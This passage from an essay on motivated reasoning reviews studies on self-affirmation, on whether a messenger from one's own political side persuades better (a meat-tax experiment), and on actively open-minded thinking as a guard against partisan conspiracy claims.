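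These experiments did not repeat the death penalty study exactly. Some gave people no threatening evidence to read, so those participants may have had nothing to be defensive about. Self-affirmation may still work in the right conditions, but a Keynesian can't rely on it when it failed in eleven attempts by people who hoped it would succeed.

### A messenger from one's own side

If people resist evidence because it seems to attack their group, they might accept it from a fellow member. Carpenter and Cruz tested this in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning* (2026), using arguments for a 10% federal tax on meat to slow climate change, a policy they expected conservatives to dislike.

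In the first study, 651 Americans read the same message from an organization described as conservative, liberal or bipartisan. On the whole, people were no more willing to promote the tax when the organization matched their politics. In the second, 855 people read similar arguments from a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the head of an agriculture company. The liberal professor moved strong Democrats more than the other speakers did and moved strong Republicans less. The conservative host had no such advantage with Republicans.

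Republicans may not have accepted the host as one of their own. They reported feeling that they had less in common with him than Democrats did, presumably because he was arguing for a meat tax. An economist who presents evidence against a Keynesian tenet to other Keynesians could have the same trouble, since presenting it may make them doubt she is still a Keynesian.

Carpenter and Cruz also measured how much people's politics mattered to their sense of who they were. They expected sharing an identity with the source to make the most difference to people who cared most about that identity. But in the first study, the source mattered mainly to people with weak attachments. Republicans with strong attachments hardly moved, whoever was speaking. In the second study, strength of attachment made no clear difference to opinions of the meat tax. If identification were the main cause of biased reasoning,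 its strength should have mattered more consistently.

Even a successful trial would have shown only how to persuade someone who holds a label, not how to help her think. If a Republican accepts a tax because another Republican recommends it, she is still judging the policy by its source, and she would presumably accept a bad policy from the same person.

### Open-mindedness as a trait

A person can also have a label and be open-minded about it. *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 682 Americans by Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak that compared being liberal with actively open-minded thinking. Kahan had found that this trait went with sharper division over climate change.

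Open-mindedness and liberalism were moderately correlated, at about 0.35. Stanovich and Toplak wrote nine poorly supported claims designed to appeal to liberals, such as that prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students. Liberals tended to agree with these claims, but people who scored high on open-mindedness tended to disagree, even though they were more liberal on average. High scorers were also better at telling real conspiracies from false ones.

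Stanovich and Toplak chose only claims meant to tempt liberals, so the survey can't show whether open-minded conservatives resist their own side's claims equally well. It also relied on people's descriptions of themselves. Kahan's finding suggests that people who endorse open-mindedness may not end up agreeing with each other, though such people were somewhat more accurate in the forecasting tournaments.

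None of these researchers tried to make anyone more open-minded. Stanovich and Toplak plan to find out next whether high scorers think well because they are open-minded or because they are more intelligent. If open-mindedness is the reason, someone would still have to show that a committed Keynesian or Stoic can learn it.
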